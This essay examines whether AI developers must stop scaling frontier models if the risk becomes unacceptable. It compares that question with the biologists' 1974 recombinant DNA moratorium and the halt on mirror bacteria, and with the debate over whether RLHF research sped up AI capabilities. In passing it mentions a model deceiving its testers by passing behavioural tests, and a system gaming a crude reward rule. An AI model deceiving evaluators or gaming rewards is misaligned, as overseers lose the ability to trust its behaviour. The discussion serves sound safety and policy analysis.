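# Whether AI developers must stop scaling if it is too dangerous, and the ethics of research that may advance capabilities

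## The argument that developers must stop if scaling is too dangerous

Scaling means making artificial intelligence (AI) models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have built their most advanced models this way, and leading figures at both warn that continuing could end in catastrophe. One reason they give for continuing is that nobody can learn to make powerful AI safe without building it. That reason seems to imply that developers have a duty to stop if the danger becomes too great. People who accept this duty still disagree about when it would take effect and whether companies under heavy commercial pressure would honor it. Individual researchers face a related question, because their work on safety sometimes makes AI more capable.

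### Scaling, alignment and the ways of stopping

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists data, computing power and better algorithms as the three main sources of improvement in AI. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out "scaling laws", which show that models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data. Anthropic attributed most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early language models, to a roughly 250-fold increase in computing power, and in 2023 it thought a further thousandfold increase over five years was likely.

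Scaling laws predict that a larger model will perform better, but they don't explain how it works. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Engineers repeat a simple optimization step an enormous number of times, producing a system whose overall behavior nobody can fully describe. Pachocki regards large training runs as experiments, which sometimes surprise the people who run them. The scaling paradigm is this approach of building very large neural networks whose abilities come from training rather than design and whose workings nobody understands well. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

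Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Pachocki divides it into goal alignment (whether the system tries to do the task it is given) and value alignment (whether it acts reasonably, from principles, when its instructions are unclear or its surroundings unfamiliar). Value alignment is harder to achieve, because a model that behaved well throughout training may behave differently in situations unlike those it was trained on. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. The border between the two fields is blurred. Anthropic uses the term "alignment capabilities" for methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and admits that these often make them more valuable too. A capability side effect is an advance in what AI can do that results from work meant to make it safer.

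"Stopping" is just as vague a term. In a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately lower rate. Companies call this "pacing", and Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. A pause is a temporary stop to some or all development, with the expectation that it will resume. Anthropic's postponement of its next model's main training run from November 2026 to January is a limited pause. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the news on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

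A halt has no set end and lifts only if someone shows that continuing is safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an international agreement for such a halt. It would stop dangerous advances until development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe, while leaving current, safe applications in use. Abandonment goes further and means giving up a method of building AI, whether or not another replaces it. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend abandoning the scaling paradigm in *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, though they see no reason in principle why humanity could not one day build a safe superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) by other means.

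### The premises

The argument has four steps.

1. Developers can best learn how to make advanced AI safe by working on frontier models.
2. Developers who take safety seriously may therefore build frontier models.
3. This permission lasts only while the risk of building them stays acceptable.
4. If the risk becomes unacceptable, these developers must stop scaling, even if nobody knows a safer route to advanced AI.

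In 2023, Anthropic gave four reasons for the first step. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic added that outsiders with ordinary access cannot do much of this work, since it requires changing a model's training and examining its internals. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from 2023, made a similar argument about releasing models rather than studying them. It argued that releasing a series of weaker systems would help society learn to cope, and would avoid having only one chance to get a powerful one right.

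The second step follows less easily. Anthropic acknowledged that research motivated by safety might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. But it also saw a danger that the most careful researchers would only ever study systems far behind the frontier, and it described its position as a balancing act.

Companies often support the second step with a different reason. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of the character it wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. This is close to the replaceability argument, the claim that refusing to do harmful work changes nothing because someone else will do it.

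The two reasons lead to different stopping points. A company that builds in order to learn should stop once the lessons are no longer worth the danger, but one that builds because others will can continue as long as its rivals would do worse, however high the absolute risk. A company that relies on both reasons can switch from the first to the second as the danger grows, and never reach a point where it must stop.

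The third step follows from the purpose of the work. Someone who builds something dangerous to prevent a catastrophe is no longer justified once building it is more likely to cause the catastrophe than to prevent it. The first two steps do not settle the separate question of how much risk is acceptable short of that point.

### The best route and a permissible route

People most easily overlook the last clause of the fourth step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three ways to reach superintelligence, which carry a 40, 25 and 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that scaling by a careful company is the 10 percent way. The company could truthfully say that its route is the safest of the three. But that doesn't settle whether anyone may take it, because the comparison leaves out the options of waiting or not building superintelligence at all.

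MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* makes this argument against companies that cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to go forward and learn along the way. MIRI replies that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, the obvious course is to wait until someone can build it without that risk.

Not building AI would also do harm, as Amodei argues forcefully. He believes AI might cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Holding back would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. The case for scaling therefore depends on weighing these harms against those of building, and calling scaling "the best route" is no substitute for that comparison.

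Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to work on the character of Anthropic's models. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, concludes that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk to human survival from developing it. He thinks this probably holds even for someone who cares only about people alive today, because those people would also be better off if developers spent at least a few more years learning how to make it safe. The only justification he thinks could work is that somebody else might build it anyway. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company do what Anthropic is doing, but he denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down alone in the world as it is.

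That position is coherent. A company can be justified in taking a route that humanity ought not to take, because of what other companies are doing. But that defense depends entirely on the claim about the other companies. *Claude's Constitution* makes a similar but milder concession, that a wiser civilization would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

### What developers have already accepted

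Anthropic, itself an AI developer, included the duty to stop in *Core views on AI safety*. It laid out three scenarios for how hard safety would prove to be and declined to guess which was right.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can avert it, and Anthropic expected its own research to matter most here. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more intelligent than people, so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence that safety methods fail and to warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent dangerous AI. For a "near-pessimistic" case, it mentioned concentrating on safety research and "halting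 AI progress in the meantime".

It is hard to know which scenario is real because, as Anthropic warned, the most pessimistic cases might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes every behavioral test may be well aligned or may be deceiving its testers. Anthropic's hope for telling the two apart was interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal workings, but it called even that very difficult. It therefore concluded that it should always act as though the pessimistic scenario may be true, unless there is sufficient evidence that it is not. It also planned to commit publicly to training models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. That plan led to its scaling policy, which included a promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in 2026.

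Other companies have since made the same conditional promise. In May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do when a model becomes dangerous. A framework may include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

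Later statements vary in how much they promise. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that "obviously, no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them, which would still allow a company to train one. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads consumer AI at Microsoft, went further in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), saying that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that could "run away from us". He thought this was a rather novel position in the industry, although companies had signed the Seoul commitments a year and a half earlier. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that confidence in safety has to constrain scaling, and that OpenAI would unilaterally withhold further scaling if needed.

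Amodei (2026) makes the plainest statement of this argument, and one of the most recent, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. On the last point, he adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

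If his sentence is taken literally, Amodei accepts the fourth step of the argument, but his position is weaker than Anthropic's 2023 position in one respect. He would have the company continue until it changes its mind, whereas *Core views on AI safety* told it to assume the worst until evidence ruled that out. Anthropic also has strong reason to keep believing that careful work can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this view rather than arguing for it, and that he has to hold it because nothing else would justify the company's strategy. The view could still be true, but outsiders can check little about a promise to stop if Anthropic no longer holds it.

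### Where people dispute the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the first step. They say existing models already show enough unexplained behavior to keep researchers busy for decades, and they tell executives who scaled up only to study alignment, "You can stop pushing." Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment on the models of the day was like studying human psychology through bacteria, but he calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. The dispute is over whether safety research still needs stronger models.

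The third step requires a standard for acceptable risk, but none has been agreed. Carlsmith puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. Amodei says that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small. Two people could accept every step of the argument and still disagree about whether developers must stop now, because they disagree about whether scaling has already passed the limit of acceptable risk.

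Competition makes the fourth step harder to defend. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company stops, the others may reach the same point slightly later and with less care. Carlsmith considers the reply that each company should follow the rule it wants all of them to follow. He answers that some competitors intend to continue regardless of what others do.

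In an interview quoted by a commenter on Carlsmith's post, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking only for himself, said he would walk away if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to: "I don't want to be a part of this." If the signs were unclear, he would first ask what a pause could accomplish, and whether a public announcement would bring regulation or only ridicule. His first answer does not depend on what rivals do, because it treats taking part as wrong in itself past a certain point. If that is right, the replaceability argument fails in the most dangerous cases.

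Whatever duty developers have to stop, their incentives favor continuing. Matuschak, in reading notes titled *Anthropic*, found *Core views on AI safety* unpersuasive largely because it doesn't discuss anyone's incentives, though founders, funders and employees would all face enormous ones to accelerate. The sums involved have since become very large. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised from investors and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, which only growing revenue can pay for. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Stopping could also destroy the value of employees' shares. Carlsmith, who decided to accept his for the time being, concedes that dropping out of the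 race could cost people in his position a lot of money. National competition adds a patriotic reason to continue, which Amodei relies on. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would, "despite all the commercial and institutional momentum to the contrary".

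## Biologists who halted their own research: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Biologists have twice stopped their own promising work because they thought it might be too dangerous. In 1974 they paused certain genetic engineering experiments, then resumed most of that research under safety rules seven months later. In 2024 another group concluded that nobody should build a "mirror" bacterium, and the members who had hoped to build one halted that work.

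### The 1974 moratorium

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different species into what they called recombinant DNA. To copy it, they usually put it into a plasmid (a loop of DNA that replicates by itself inside a bacterium) and let the bacterium multiply. They had already put frog and fruit fly DNA into *Escherichia coli*, and several groups were planning to use DNA from viruses and other animals.

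*E. coli* was a worrying host because some strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease. A gene inserted into *E. coli* in a laboratory might therefore spread among people, animals or plants, with unpredictable effects. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to investigate the danger, and the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg chaired the committee that did so.

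That committee published its answer in the journal *Science* in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists around the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, which the committee feared might make cancer more common. They asked scientists only to think carefully before doing a third type, joining animal DNA to bacterial plasmids. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

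The eleven signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their request would delay, and possibly end, some worthwhile experiments. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer, David Hogness and Ronald Davis were restricting their own field by signing, and the letter cited their work to show what the technique could do. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The nearest precedent, according to Time's *Doomsday*, was in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

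### Matching containment to risk at Asilomar

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that participants agreed most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. Scientists would have to plan containment into every experiment and match its strictness to the estimated risk. The organizers set out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that nobody should yet attempt.

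| Estimated risk | Examples of experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Also restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Also gloves, negative air pressure, hosts that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
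| High | Making the more virulent human pathogens resistant to further antibiotics | Also air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |
| Too high for now | Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes; growing more than 10 liters of bacteria that could make harmful products | None adequate |

The weakened hosts did much to make this compromise possible. Participants realized they could engineer bacteria and plasmids that barely multiplied outside a laboratory. They expected these to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude" and agreed to share them freely. They acknowledged that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and treated their ratings as provisional, to be raised or lowered with experience.

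In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for the researchers it funded. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the Asilomar rules as their model. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years, as the feared harms failed to appear. NIH scientists also ran one of the experiments that had caused the most alarm. Under strict containment, they put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

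Even if the danger that prompted the moratorium did not exist, nobody knew that in 1974, and finding out delayed some experiments by seven months and others by a few years. The case gives some support to AI developers who say they must build in order to learn, since biologists could not have tested recombinant bacteria without making any. But the biologists stopped first and resumed only after agreeing on containment. They could also make weakened bacteria at small scale and learn from them before anyone made the stronger version.

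### The complaint that scientists kept the decision to themselves

Critics objected to the narrow scope of the Asilomar conference and to biologists' control over it. The summary statement is almost entirely about organisms escaping from laboratories. It omits biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, and mentions large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture only in passing. Lawyers attended, but all five organizers were biologists. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. The next year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, suspended the riskier experiments there while a panel of residents reviewed them.

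In the organizers' defense, they had published their concerns when they could have kept quiet, and had asked a government agency to take over. Keeping the question narrow also meant that experiments could answer it. If the meeting had also tried to settle germ warfare and human genetic engineering, it would probably have ended without any rules.

That is a good defense of the agenda, but it is less convincing on who should decide, because the people estimating the risk also wanted to do the experiments. Outsiders also proved capable of judging, since the Cambridge residents, who were not specialists, let the research go ahead with extra safeguards. AI companies have a stronger conflict of interest of the same kind, because they set their own limits on risk and have investors to satisfy.

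### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Scientists would have to build it, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

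A mirror bacterium would function as well as the ordinary bacterium it was copied from. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that the danger comes from how it would interact with other organisms. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. The body must cut an invader's proteins into pieces before it can mount some of its most important responses, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin or gut, but the immune system usually clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply there, in people and in many other animals, and plants appear to have similar weaknesses.

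Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues judge that many environments and possible hosts contain enough of these to sustain mirror bacteria, even though much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Genetic engineers could also enable mirror bacteria to digest common sugars. The authors could not rule out a worst case in which mirror bacteria spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

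They considered the solution that had worked at Asilomar but rejected it, because it relies on being able to contain a mistake or live with its consequences, and they thought neither was assured with mirror bacteria. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and another laboratory could remove it on purpose. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people, but nobody could treat the whole biosphere.

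### What the authors gave up and what they asked for

"Confronting risks of mirror life", a paper with 38 authors, recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". It asked funders to refuse such work and governments to consider laws against it. It also recommended preventing two of the steps toward mirror life, which are making a complete mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins. It proposed no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which may become long-lasting drugs, and supported continuing most research on building ordinary cells from scratch. The American Association of Immunologists (2025) described the accompanying 299-page technical report as a call to halt mirror life research.

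Most of the authors were skeptical of the danger at first, and for some, creating mirror bacteria had been a "long-term aspirational goal". Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, the first author, had been working toward a mirror cell and dropped the project. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* confirms that other authors had also worked on mirror life before deciding against it. Their warning was more credible because some of them were giving up their own research.

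Warnings alone had achieved little before. A 1992 letter to *Science* pointed out that mirror life would resist attack from normal life (quoted in Smith's 2025 slides for a US National Academies workshop, *Opening remarks*). Public agencies in the EU, the US and China still paid for work toward it, in some cases as recently as 2019 (Ireland, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026). According to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), nobody carried out a thorough risk assessment until building mirror life became a realistic prospect.

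Some scientists think a ban is premature, according to a *Science* news report translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). No mirror organism exists, and a broad ban could obstruct useful chemistry to prevent something that may never be possible. The effects of a ban would depend on what it covers. WHO notes that some scientists would forbid mirror ribosomes, which would let laboratories produce mirror proteins the way cells do. These ribosomes might make new drugs cheaper, but they would also be a large step toward a mirror cell. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a 2026 debate in Geneva at which the foundation's adviser Gérard Escher argued for narrow red lines instead of sweeping global frameworks.

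The case for acting early is that it would give up little. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, argue that the clearest use for mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can already make by other means. They also warn that some scientists have a vested interest in research that would bring mirror bacteria closer. A ban on the finished organism therefore seems easy to justify, but a ban on mirror ribosomes is harder to justify because it would give up something of value.

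### From a warning to rules

Institutions have responded quickly, but mostly with non-binding measures. In 2025, Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety supported the analysis's main findings. Several US funders said they would not pay for work to create mirror life, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss safeguards. In February 2026, the WHO warned that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offered few foreseeable benefits. The following month, as Ireland reports, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create it was growing, since laboratories had already made enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

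The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, is the strongest measure so far. It prohibits federal funding for several kinds of dangerous biological research, and a footnote extends this prohibition to creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognize and report prohibited work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But the government acknowledged that it would need new legislation to stop all such research, including privately funded work, and it left purely computational design of new organisms largely unrestricted. As of September, no country had banned mirror life by law.

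The wider policy has drawn heavy criticism, mainly for its treatment of ordinary disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safe facilities than prohibit studies that help to prevent and treat illness. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall objects that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. This unpredictability is a serious problem for rules about altering viruses, because a small change may have a surprising effect. It matters less for mirror bacteria, which nobody could create without a long and deliberate effort.

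### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Stopping was easier in both cases because few laboratories were involved. The 1974 committee of eleven included several pioneers of recombinant DNA, and in October 2025 Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to make mirror bacteria. Frontier AI also has few developers, so the number of developers alone is not the obstacle. But the biologists depended heavily on public grants, so a handful of agencies could turn a voluntary promise into a rule by refusing to fund work that broke it. No funder has that power over AI companies, which rely on investment and sales.

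The sums at stake were also small. Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning* reports that two related US grants from 2019 totaled nearly $4 million, and recombinant DNA had no practical applications at the time of the Asilomar meeting. Investors have put vastly more into frontier AI. A biologist who gives up on making a mirror cell can still study mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells, whereas an AI company that stops scaling may lose its business.

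Biologists could also name what they wanted to forbid. A mirror genome, for example, is a recognizable step toward a mirror bacterium. A government could set a clear limit on the computing power used to train an AI model, but it is hard to know where to put that limit because nobody can say which increase would produce a model that its developers cannot control. The dispute over mirror ribosomes shows that biologists have a milder form of this problem.

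AI has only a partial equivalent to the safer substitutes available in biology. Weakened bacteria let geneticists do nearly everything they wanted, and chemical synthesis can supply mirror molecules without creating mirror life. If AI developers stopped scaling, people could keep using today's models, and researchers could study them for years. But that would not satisfy a company that wants to sell a better model than its rivals, or someone who thinks curing most diseases will require much stronger AI.

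Halting work on mirror life was easier because the danger was distant, and experts in 2026 still placed it 10 to 30 years away. Biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 even though several groups were already planning them, so a short pause is possible when the danger is near. Distance probably matters more for a lasting halt, because people accept one more readily before anyone has built a career or a company on the work. AI developers already have customers, and they expect far more powerful systems within years.

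The biologists who warned against mirror life also reached their conclusion without building the organism. They could test mirror proteins separately and reason from well-understood biology about what a whole cell would do. If Anthropic is right that convincing evidence of danger will probably have to come from large models themselves, AI developers cannot get all the evidence they need without building potentially dangerous models, but this does not mean they may keep scaling until they have it.

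Rivalry between states is perhaps the largest difference. Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which governments were reluctant to give up because of their strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria appear to offer little advantage to anyone, so a country that refuses to make them loses little even if another country goes ahead. Governments and companies expect a great deal from advanced AI, so even one that fully believed the warnings could be afraid to stop first.

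## Alignment research that made models more capable: learning from human feedback

Research meant to make AI safer can also add to the danger. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers developed to get AI systems to do what people want. Companies then used it to turn language models into products.

### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize its reward, a number that scores its behavior. Someone has to write the rule that produces this number, which is hard for a task like cleaning a table. A system trained on a crude rule often scores well without doing what its designer wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) linked this difficulty to concerns about misaligned AI and proposed learning the rule from people's choices.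 They worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

Their method runs three processes at once:

1. The system acts in a video game or simulation, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. The reward comes from a second neural network, the reward model.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
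3. A training program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices people have made so far.

The reward model gives each clip a total score, r, and the gap between two scores predicts which clip a person will choose:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the person has a 50 percent chance of picking A. The chance rises to 73 percent if A scores one point higher and 88 percent if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

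Christiano and his coauthors trained a system using feedback from non-experts, who judged less than 1 percent of its behavior. The system learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried from between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback. It also learned to make a simulated robot do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward rule, from about an hour of feedback.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

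GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI set out to make it follow instructions, with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

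Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when its answer was supposed to rely only on a supplied text. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made the model more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have, and that for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

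Whether this made GPT-3 more capable depends on what "capable" means. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax", though mixing in some of the original training removed most of it. RLHF added little to what the model knew, but it let people get at that knowledge simply by asking, which made the model far more valuable. InstructGPT also followed bad requests. When researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size.

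OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the chatbot with the same methods as InstructGPT and slightly different data, starting from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether their field should have helped to make these models.

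### The dispute over RLHF

Paul Christiano defended his part in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in his January 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He was mainly interested in methods such as debate, which are meant to help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily judge. Like RLHF, those methods depend on expensive human evaluations, and before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI that way. He argued that researchers had to get RLHF working before they could learn how it fails or test the harder methods.

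He thought the harm was small because safety researchers were a small share of the field and were not trying to speed it up, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. His "wild" guess was that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an "overhang", a gap between what AI systems could do and what people had noticed. Progress would have been slower for a while, then more abrupt when people realized their mistake.

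Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, most of which he attributed to RLHF. He also worried that more companies would enter the race and that regulating them would become harder. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to converse directly with users and made it easy for many people to try, before the public had noticed how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

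Their disagreement narrowed when they compared estimates. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment by 2 to 5 percent, and guessed that never releasing it would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things people can) by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly toward AGI. Neither could check his guess against a world without RLHF. Habryka thought Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot showed something of what that world would be like, since it had reportedly launched without RLHF and seemed to him commercially hopeless. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

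A third critic argued that by developing RLHF, alignment researchers either achieved nothing, because companies would have developed it anyway, or made AI more dangerous, because companies would not have. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply is fair, but it weakens his defense that companies would have developed RLHF anyway. If developing it a few years early helped safety research, it could also have helped the companies.

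Christiano's groundwork argument also has a weakness, which he admitted. He had expected debate and similar methods to work with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

### Conjecture's case against accelerating

In February 2023, the alignment company Conjecture published a longer reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which rejects the assumption that someone else would soon have done the same work. Few people do cutting-edge machine learning research, and before ChatGPT they were under little market pressure, so even an obvious idea could have gone unused for years. And if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration by assuming that others would do the work anyway, the accelerations would add up.

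Conjecture also argues that small early advances lead to large differences later, because AI progress looks exponential, at least until a line of research stops producing gains. The first lethal system would then arrive sooner, leaving less time to solve alignment.

This is only partly right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 5 percent. The absolute gain keeps growing, but every later milestone arrives only about 26 days sooner, whether the discovery came early or late. Now suppose the discovery also attracts enough investment to shorten the doubling time from 12 months to 11. A milestone ten doublings away then arrives ten months sooner. An early gain is therefore especially dangerous only if it also speeds up later growth, so Habryka's claim about investment matters a great deal.

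Conjecture answers the overhang argument with the example of chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason in steps. A small group around the text game *AI Dungeon* knew of the technique for a few years before it spread. Companies then trained models to use it, which made the models considerably more capable. Conjecture believes the delay usefully slowed progress, and that using up an overhang is just another way of advancing capabilities.

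The company's best argument, which doesn't depend on any forecast, is that people should demand overwhelming evidence before accepting a case for acceleration. People gain money and prestige by finding reasons to advance capabilities, and any one group can act on such a reason without asking the others, so bad arguments for acceleration will be accepted more often than they should be. This standard is sensible for deliberate acceleration, but it is much harder to apply to research that advances capabilities as a side effect, because a great deal of useful safety research would fail it.

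### Choosing, withholding and measuring

The mildest remedy is differential development, or favoring work that helps safety more than it helps capability. For instance, critics of RLHF suggested that safety researchers study the failures RLHF would not fix and leave RLHF itself to the companies, which needed it for their products. Christiano partly agreed, writing that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research. He favored work on rare, high-stakes failures and on questions where people cannot easily check a model's answers.

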